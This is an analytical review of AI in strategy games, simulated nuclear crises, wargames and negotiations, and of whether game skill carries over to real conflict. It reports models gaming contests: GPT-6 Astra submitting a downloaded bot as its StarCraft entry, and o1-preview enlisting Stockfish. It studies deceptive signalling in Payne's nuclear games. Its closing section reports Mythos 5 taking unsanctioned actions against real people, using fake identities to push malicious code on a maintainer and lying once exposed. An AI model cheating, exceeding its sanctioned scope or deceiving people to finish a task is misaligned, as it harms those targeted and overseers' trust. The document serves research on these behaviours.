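### Wins outside the rules

凤凰网's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models each have an hour to write a bot that plays the original StarCraft. Some human-written bots also take part. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust, a strong bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and used its code in the competition. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored an earlier version of the model's code and let it continue.

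*GPT-6 Astra d'OpenAI, frustré de perdre à StarCraft, décide de tricher* reports that the model's own bot had been losing before the switch. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes the gaming site Kotaku, which wrote that the model "apparently changed strategy mid-tournament". Both headlines describe the model as frustrated, but a model that kept looking for a stronger bot would have done the same thing without frustration.

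The switch is evidence that the model persistently pursued the result, even by means outside the contest's purpose. How much it shows about the model's respect for rules depends on the instructions. If the model was told to write its own bot, it disregarded them, but if it was told only to win, it may have considered a download fair. Calling the switch deception would also require some sign that the model tried to pass the code off as its own.

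Stardust's wins are almost no evidence of GPT-6 Astra's skill at StarCraft, because Nielsen had decided years earlier how the bot would build its economy and when it would attack. The episode doesn't show that the model lacked the skill either, because McPheeters reported a few hours after the restoration that the model's repaired bot could beat top entrants.

Something similar had happened in chess, where Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish (Fortune, 2025). Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, used Stockfish itself for help. Language models had no realistic chance of beating that engine fairly, so the experiment tested what they do when they can't win within the rules. GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than o1-preview, so greater ability doesn't seem to remove the behaviour, though two cases can't show how common it is. Organisers who want to measure strategy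 can block downloads while the models write their bots, then compare the finished code with published bots before the first match.

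## Simulated crises, wargames and negotiations

Winning at StarCraft has a clear meaning, but what counts as winning a simulated international crisis can be open to argument. Players take the roles of leaders in an invented conflict, and their instructions may not define victory. They may be free to try anything they can put into words, from a private phone call to an invasion, and someone then has to judge what each action leads to. The stakes exist only in a briefing, which might state that allies will defect or that the government will fall, so the players have to decide how much these things matter.

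Experiments with language models usually restore some of a board game's structure because open-ended choices are hard to count. The designer gives the models a list of actions to choose from, or uses a formula to decide who is ahead. The models' behaviour then partly reflects that list or formula.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such experiments. It involved five models, eight invented nations, 14 simulated days and a list of 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed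 no reliable pattern. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

Without human players, such a study can't show whether people would have escalated less. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 people with national security backgrounds, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts face many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, each team recommends when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and in the second move the team recommends a response to China's reaction. The two moves offer 21 possible actions in all.

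Each model simulated 80 games, writing out a six-person team's discussion before giving its decision. The last column shows how often teams that chose de-escalation in the first move were aggressive in the second.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Aggressive after de-escalating |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
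| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

GPT-3.5 appears to be the closest match, but the count weights every action equally. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to recommend firing at the Chinese vessels. It did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation.

The simulated teams hardly ever argued, even when the prompt asked for disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues also described every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in what the teams chose. The models were evidently producing a generic team's decision, regardless of how its members were described.

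Nobody seems to have repeated this game with newer models, but Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the briefings and menus of actions that students at US universities had used in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

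Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students at about this rate. A second group of students might have matched the first just as rarely, but the study can't show this because only one group played each role.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play against each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

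1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it trusted the other side.
2. It forecast the other side's next action.
3. It declared an intended action, called the signal, and privately chose its real action, which could be different.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side with the more extreme action. A bigger gap between the actions moved more territory.

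The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw a description of each action but not the value, between −95 and 1,000, that the simulation gave it. A lead of five points of territory won the game. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

The win–loss records in the table exclude games that a model played against a copy of itself. A signal counts as matched if the action was within 50 points of it.

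| Model | Record without deadline | Record with deadline | Signals matched | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% | 149 points |

Claude's signals were reliable when little was at stake. It did what it had declared 84% of the time for actions valued below 200, but went further than declared 70% of the time for actions valued between 200 and 500. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it, and some of Claude's private reasoning supports that interpretation. In one quoted passage, Claude expects its opponent to count on its restraint and writes that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

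The percentages are weaker evidence of deception than that passage because, according to Payne's appendix, a player sees the other side's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action that side chose. A false signal therefore can't mislead the opponent about the move it describes, though it can affect what the opponent expects later.

The simulation also had accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. At least some of these accidents look like broken promises in the data. For example, Payne lists one of GPT-5.2's turns as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, but GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it had signaled, and an accident raised it.

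The models often forecast well but struggled to explain behaviour unlike their own. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going further than it had signalled, attributed this to "poor self-calibration", and lost the game. In a game with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened nuclear attacks on major cities and gained enough territory to win as a result.

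Payne also describes a game in which Gemini forecast another nuclear threat from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, but an accident turned it into an all-out attack that destroyed Gemini. Gemini had correctly predicted a threat, but underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would go.

### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2's actions changed along with its results when it faced a deadline. The average value of its actions rose from 78 to 200. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline, compared with one of the six without. These counts include games against a copy of itself.

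One deadline scenario was a race for mineral deposits in which the side holding more territory after 15 turns won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. A player that cares only about the result should gamble in that position. Nuclear combat destroyed military forces in the simulation, but civilian deaths had no effect on who won.

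With so few games, GPT-5.2's wins would split at least this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. The change in its actions is stronger evidence that deadlines matter than the change in its win-loss record.

It is less clear that the deadlines caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. The scenarios without deadlines involved alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and one briefing included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same story with and without a time limit would separate them.

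### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. The first figure includes any game in which a player took an action valued at 450 or more, and those actions include two kinds of threat as well as actual attacks. A 40-turn game counts the same whether a player crossed that threshold once or twenty times.

A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that actions at this level made up at most 11% of any model's choices. It also counts 46 accidents, all of which escalated the conflict. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two because accidents changed GPT-5.2's choices and one because Gemini deliberately chose it. Gemini's choice is still a serious finding, but a much smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

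The models never chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that conceded something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and accidents can't explain this. The closest they came was returning all forces to their starting positions, in 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and less often after those valued at 450 or more.

The rule for territory may be part of the explanation. Under it, a side that backed down while its opponent pressed on would lose ground, and this loss was visible to the models from turn to turn. In a real crisis, by contrast, a small concession sometimes ends the dispute.

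A different format gives much lower rates of nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, single questions about what a nuclear-armed state should do in a crisis. Experts in international relations wrote the 76 scenarios. Each had five possible answers: no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

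Some of the difference comes from counting games instead of choices. Payne's games with deadlines lasted 11 turns on average, and a player that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would use them at least once in about 20% of games of that length. But GPT-5.2 used them in all eight of its deadline games, so its situation must also have mattered.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Researchers who run each scenario only a few times could easily mistake this variation for a consistent tendency in the model.

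### A familiar story or an explicit goal

One explanation for the escalation is that models reproduce patterns from their training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and that much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the 2024 escalation study, and her team similarly suggest that crises that end peacefully leave fewer detailed accounts for models to learn from.

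Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same Cold War setting, and that each kept its style whichever country it led. This fairly answers the claim that the setting determined everything, but each model may have been following a different familiar story. For example, Gemini often described its unpredictability as a strategy, and the simulation had introduced one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic.

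Models can repeat history instead of responding to the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a set of Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Their main experiment points to a different cause of escalation, which is giving a player an explicit objective. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players could set their own aims and describe any move they liked. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

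League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes more from the goals a game sets than from the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in two ways, because his models had a fixed menu and the scenario gave them objectives. The two explanations are also compatible, since a goal may lead a model to look for a way to win and the strategy texts may supply the methods. Still, GPT-5.2's training was the same in all of Payne's games, so training alone can't explain why it was restrained in some and escalated in others.

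The wording of a question has some effect even when there is no game to win. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. Changing the country had a larger effect. The average share was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

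### Nothing to mark the answers against

When experts and models disagree in a wargame, the experts aren't necessarily right. Their choices have no real consequences, and League and Dawson note that games encourage players to act where real leaders might wait. Most wargames are also run too few times to separate the players' habits from chance. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so neither the experts' nor the models' choices at the top of the escalation ladder can be compared with real decisions.

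Panda and Reddie defend human wargames on other grounds. They value them because players can discuss afterwards how and why they reached a decision. They think games played entirely by models teach us only about models. League and Dawson agree but consider this a good reason to run such games, because leaders may increasingly decide with help from AI. Payne makes the same point in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne says models already advise human strategists, although nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles. That makes the models' behaviour worth studying whether or not it resembles a human's, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour predicts real conflict.

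League and Dawson propose comparing models' play with optimal play as one partial remedy. Researchers can calculate optimal play for some negotiations, but not for a nuclear crisis.

### Negotiating with private information

Suppose a seller has an item that costs nothing to make. The buyer values it at 10 with a probability of 80% and at 6 otherwise, and only the buyer knows which. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides. The seller can ask for a high price *p* at first and drop to 6 in the second round. A buyer who values the item at 10 will accept the first price only if

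10 − *p* ≥ 0.9 × (10 − 6)

so *p* can be at most 6.4. With that first price, the seller earns 0.8 × 6.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 6 = 6.2 on average, slightly more than the 6 from offering the low price at once.

The buyer with the higher value keeps a surplus of 3.6. If the seller had known that value, it could have charged 10 and left the buyer with nothing, so the buyer gains by hiding it. Bargaining still lasts only 1.2 rounds on average, because the buyer would lose more by waiting than it would gain from the small discount.

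Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a more complicated version in which a buyer with private information about demand bargains with a seller over quantity and payment. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. At equilibrium, a deal should take 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98.

The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. Delay then reduced that gain by 21% to 34%, depending on the penalty for each round of waiting. The slow bargaining used up part of whatever a buyer earned by hiding its demand. More capable models created more value, and the model's provider strongly affected how the two sides divided it.

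These models would have looked nearly perfect if measured by agreement rate alone. The calculated benchmark shows a weakness that a judge reading the transcripts might miss, because a polite third round of offers looks like careful negotiating.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote and revised instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning were all important to how well the agents did, as they are in negotiations between people. Warmth may matter because language models learn from human conversations, in which friendliness often gets a friendly answer.

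The competition is weaker evidence that warmth causes better results, because the participants chose their own instructions. Those who made their agents warm may also have prepared them better in other ways, and an agent with no plan might gain little from warmth.

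## The argument from games to real conflicts

Some researchers who build game-playing programs expect them to be useful well beyond games. According to Zewe, people could adapt the program that won at Stratego for business negotiations, cybersecurity or military manoeuvres. Whether game results support that expectation depends on what is supposed to carry over from games to real conflicts.

### Skill, method and forecast

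A skill transfers if a trained system does well in a new setting without further training. A method transfers if it can be used to train a strong system for the new setting. AlphaZero's method transferred between chess and Go, but its skill did not. The same method produced strong systems for both games, but the network trained on chess can't play Go.

Results in one setting transfer to another if they correctly predict what happens there. Shadarevian and colleagues' ranking of language models on invented card games also predicted how the models would rank in other games. Payne's simulated nuclear crises are alarming only insofar as they predict what models would do elsewhere.

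Ataraxos's win over Niemeijer shows that the program is skilled at Stratego, and its low training cost counts in favor of the training method. Neither is evidence that Ataraxos itself could negotiate a ceasefire.

To get from victories in games to superior strategy in real conflicts, one needs four premises:

1. Games exercise the abilities that real conflicts need.
2. The methods that win games are general.
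3. The conditions that let those methods succeed also exist outside games.
4. Better strategy gives a decisive edge.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

### Shared abilities

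Sokota and colleagues support this premise by arguing that most real contests also involve hidden information. Eugene Vinitsky, a member of the group, expects progress in such games to carry over to other settings, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026). In the same article, Gabriele Farina, also of the Ataraxos team, adds that the term "game" covers any strategic interaction between several parties.

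Game theory treats real conflicts as games, and some of the mathematics carries over from one to the other. A customs officer deciding how many lorries to search faces much the same problem as a poker player deciding how many bets to call. Searching too few makes smuggling profitable, while searching them all causes delays that cost more than the smuggling.

But a board game can fit a definition that covers every conflict and still lack the hard parts of real ones. A Stratego player knows which 40 pieces the opponent has and only has to work out where they are. A military commander may not know what weapons the enemy has, what it wants, or whether a third country will join in. Straka and colleagues point out that Generals.io also involves no chance once the map is generated, although their agent still has to cope with fog and simultaneous moves.

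The AI researcher François Chollet raised a more general objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at one task is weak evidence of general ability, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. He would instead measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks. Game programs look less impressive by that standard. A person who played ten games of Stratego a day for forty years would play 146,000 games, and Ataraxos trained on more than a thousand times as many.

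People who expect AI to become superhuman at strategy can reply that a system that learns inefficiently can still win a conflict. That seems right, but it supports their view only where the system can get enough practice. Language models may be better evidence for their view, since the strongest ones played Shadarevian and colleagues' unfamiliar card games well without practising them.

Game results are good evidence of some skills that real conflicts require, such as planning under known rules and deciding how often to bluff. They are much weaker evidence that an AI can work out what a conflict is about and who is in it, because the rules of a game specify both in advance.

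### General methods

Recent results suggest that not every new game needs its own algorithm, so each new kind of conflict may not have to wait for a breakthrough. The method behind Ataraxos now covers Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Zewe reports that the system also outperformed top human players in games with different rules and designs.

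The study that MIT describes tested policy-gradient methods, an even more general approach. These methods adjust a network in small steps to make actions that led to good results more likely. They date from the 1990s, and their inventors didn't have strategy games in mind. Most researchers assumed that algorithms built on game theory would do better when information is hidden.

To check, the researchers trained networks with both kinds of algorithm on five hidden-information games: two versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe (in which players can't see the opponent's moves), two versions of the board game Hex, and Liar's Dice. They calculated each network's exploitability and played the networks against each other. The policy-gradient networks were less exploitable and won the head-to-head matches.

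The exploitability result is the more valuable of the two because calculating the worst case would reveal a flaw like KataGo's, which ordinary games rarely expose. The games in the study had up to 30 billion states, about 100,000 times more than the games for which researchers had usually calculated exploitability. They are still far smaller than Stratego, let alone anything resembling a war.

In their Generals.io experiments, Straka and colleagues left out the explicit penalty that keeps Ataraxos's updates small, and training remained stable. This suggests that the recipe can be even simpler.

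There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to real conflicts. First, all five games in the MIT study have two players with opposed interests, while most real conflicts have several sides that share some interests. Straka and colleagues' simulator can run team games and free-for-alls, but they trained their agent only for one-on-one games. Second, a general training method still produces an agent specialised for one game, which has to be retrained from scratch when the game changes.

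Hanabi and dou dizhu partly address the first concern, because both involve partners. The second matters less as training takes less compute, since a new player needs only a week on a few chips. This premise has the best support of the four, as long as it is limited to the method and to contests that a computer can simulate.

### The conditions for success

Games give developers an exact simulator, millions of repeats, fixed rules, a clear winner and equal starting forces. Straka and colleagues' simulator, for example, can run 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics chip when players move at random. Each second of simulation covers about 248 days of play at the normal pace of two turns a second. In the ranked games that the researchers replayed, the simulated board matched the real one on every cell of every turn, which is a more thorough check than anyone could make of a simulated war.

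The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, explain why the repeats matter. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each decision has a probability *d* of leading to a dead end. The chance of getting through *H* decisions and learning something useful is

(1 − *d*)^*H*

If *d* is 2%, a system gets through 20 decisions 67% of the time but 400 decisions only 0.03% of the time. In a game, a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which it can't do in the real world. The Generals.io agent's developers could similarly adjust the starting distance between the generals, and they increased it only when the agent won at least 60% of its test games against a player that moved at random.

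Some real contests come closer to these conditions than others. In a cyberattack, for example, both sides can practise on copies of the network.

| Condition | Generals.io | Attack on a computer network | War between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Yes | In part: the machines, but not the people who run them | No |
| Millions of repeats | Yes | On copies, but not on the real target | No |
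| Fixed rules | Yes | Until the defender changes the software | No |
| Clear winner | Yes | Often, such as when the attacker reaches a protected file | Often disputed |
| Equal starting forces | Nearly | No | Rarely |

A possible reply is that a simulator needn't be exact, because a system trained on many simulators that are wrong in different ways may learn to cope with a reality that matches none of them. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested something like this on a small scale. They trained a small language model on the records of game-playing programs, then had it play 15 unfamiliar games. It scored 39.9%, counting draws as half a win. When the training records came from 50 variations on five games, with small changes to scoring, movement or the conditions for winning, it scored 42.4%.

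The improvement is small, and board games resemble each other much more than they resemble wars. Developers also have to know roughly what to vary in a simulator. It may still be useful if it gets a missile's range wrong, but if it leaves out an ally's domestic politics, a system trained on it may learn the wrong strategy no matter how many versions developers create.

This premise is mostly false now for wars and diplomacy. It is partly true for technical contests such as cyberattacks, where I expect game-style training to be useful first.

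### How much better strategy is worth

In a game, a modest advantage in judgment can produce a very one-sided score, and some people expect the same in the real world. Barak and Edelman note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts "strategizing", the ability to plan for distant goals, among the superpowers an AI might develop.

Barak and Edelman doubt that this superpower would help much. They argue that real events depend on many people who are hard to predict, so forecasts get worse with time until even the best are no better than a rule of thumb. Their main example is the weather. Greater intelligence would therefore help a good deal over days or weeks but much less over years.

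A simple formula shows how severe the limit could be. Suppose a small error ε in what a forecaster knows doubles every *D* months, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. It then remains useful for

*t* = *D* · log₂(Δ/ε)

months. If *D* is one month, a forecaster with information ten times as accurate can see 3.3 months further ahead. Information a million times as accurate adds only 20 months. Barak and Edelman don't claim that human affairs meet the formal definition of chaos, so this is an illustration of their argument rather than an estimate.

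They also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average as young men, while doctors had scored 1.2 above. If mental ability were the key to long-term leadership, one would expect the leaders to score higher. But heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees had scored only 0.4 above average, so ability does seem to rise with company size. The scores also describe the people who got these jobs, who may not be the people who would do them best.

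Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI strategist's opponents would have AI too. They imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers. The landmark matches at Stratego and Generals.io are weak evidence about that contest, because the humans played without programs of their own. Teams of humans and AI may not keep an advantage, however. In chess, such teams used to beat programs playing alone, but major tournaments for them seem to have died out. Barak and Edelman suppose that this happened because the human no longer added anything.

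Readers of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one plan that gives it a large advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists. Readers also disputed the essay's division of jobs, arguing that scientists pursue programmes that last decades and many chief executives look no further than the next quarter.

A third reply is that a good strategist doesn't need to see far ahead, because it can act, look at the result and plan again. Suppose a conflict consists of many separate contests, one side has a 52% chance of winning each, and whoever wins the most contests wins the conflict. That side wins 66% of conflicts with 101 contests and 90% of those with 1,001. Small short-term advantages can therefore add up to a large long-term one, even if nobody can predict events a year ahead.

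This is a good answer to the argument from weather, but it assumes that the sides start equal and that early losses don't affect later contests. In Frederick Lanchester's classic model of combat, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units. Fighting strength then equals the quality of the units times the square of their number, so an army outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to match its enemy, a disadvantage few strategists could overcome.

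Better strategy probably decides short contests between well-matched sides. Nobody has tested whether it also decides long conflicts between unequal sides, and Barak and Edelman's arguments give some reason to doubt that it does.

### Language models trained on games

The lack of a simulator for real conflicts could matter less for language models, because they learn about conflict from text and can discuss a new one without practice. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, as with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. If training on games also improves a model's reasoning elsewhere, then the skills it learns in games can transfer, as well as the training method.

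Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tested this with tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. The models learned by self-play, from results alone. Because one side may have an advantage, the researchers kept a separate running average *b* of the results for each role in each game, and trained on

*A* = *R* − *b*

where *R* is the result. A win from a strong starting position then counts for less than a win from a weak one. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

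The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning unrelated to the games. Molfetta and colleagues ran a similar experiment with six mathematics tests, but trained with lessons from a specialised game system instead of self-play. The table shows average scores before and after training.

| Model | Starting point | Liu and colleagues | Molfetta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
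| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model | 34.0 → 44.5 | 24.1 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base model | 39.5 → 49.6 | |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base model | 25.8 → 33.8 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained to follow instructions | 23.9 → 25.9 | 19.5 → 19.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Trained to reason | | 48.3 → 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason | 60.4 → 61.8 | |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Trained to reason | | 74.9 → 75.0 |

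A ten-point gain in mathematics from playing tic-tac-toe and poker is remarkable. Liu and colleagues found some of the same habits in both, such as working through a problem case by case. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 25,000 games played by a larger model instead of self-play, which raised its average by only 5.7 points. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites another example of transfer, a study in which training on arcade games improved a model's reasoning about images.

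But base models, which have had little training beyond predicting text, made nearly all the large gains. Models that already followed instructions or reasoned well gained little or nothing. This suggests that the games mostly taught the base models to use abilities they already had.

Several details support that reading. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and poker against a fixed opponent, so it may have had trouble giving a valid answer. Training on tic-tac-toe alone raised its win rate in the game Truth and Deception from 50% to 80%, and training on the trading game raised it to 83%. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information and nothing to lie about, so most of the improvement can't have come from practice at deception.

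The starting scores are also unreliable. On the six mathematics tests that Molfetta and colleagues used, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.1 in their measurements and 32.4 in Liu and colleagues' results. Differences in prompts or settings can evidently shift the score by eight points, which is most of the gain that Molfetta and colleagues report.

The model also improves without a superhuman teacher. When Molfetta and colleagues replaced the game system's lessons with lessons from a simple program that followed fixed rules, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 9.8 points instead of 12.5, so expert strategy accounts for at most 2.7 points of the original gain.

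*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked for the same limit in a model that set itself programming problems. It counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct. A model that is right with probability *p* on each attempt solves the problem with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose training raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 40%. With one attempt, the trained model succeeds four times as often, but with 50 attempts both models almost always succeed at least once. In the study, the self-play model did not exceed what its base model could do with many attempts. If game training works the same way, it makes a model produce good answers more reliably but adds few that the base model couldn't already produce.

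*Stratagem* (2026), a later method, reports gains over SPIRAL in three unfamiliar games, with the smallest in Truth and Deception. It did best on six of nine benchmarks when trained on several games instead of one, so variety in training seems to help.

These experiments show that some skill transfers from games to exam questions, mainly in small and relatively untrained models. None tested negotiation with people or decisions in a crisis. A more relevant experiment would train a strong model on games and then test it in Liang and Xu's negotiations, where researchers can calculate the best possible play.

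### Deception in a real task

In July 2026, language models deceived real people outside any game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The models had internet access, and the institute had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

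In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that when someone exposed the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history, claimed the malicious part was an accident, and posted more fake endorsements. It timed these endorsements to look independent.

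The model kept up a false story when challenged, as in Blood on the Clocktower, but nobody had given it a role that required lying or told it not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but the model also behaved this way in some correctly configured runs.

The maintainer refused the code, so the deception failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model may deceive people to finish a task, but not that it deceives better than a human fraudster. AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

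The model's beliefs are less clear, since it described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to return the model to the point just before the attack. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

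After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section telling it not to. The researchers think its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

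In a test of eight models across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or less.

These figures also show why a game score may not predict deception well outside the game. Claude Opus 5.5 manipulated the other players skilfully in one of Patel's games, but never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios. Because lying is part of the game, the score measures how well a model can deceive, whereas the scenarios test whether it will deceive when its task doesn't call for it.

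The comparison is imperfect because the newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which may have made them more careful. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have treated the attack as harmless. All the scenarios involved cybersecurity, and models may behave differently in a negotiation. A benchmark would be more useful for forecasting if it included games that a model could win honestly and recorded how often it lied anyway.
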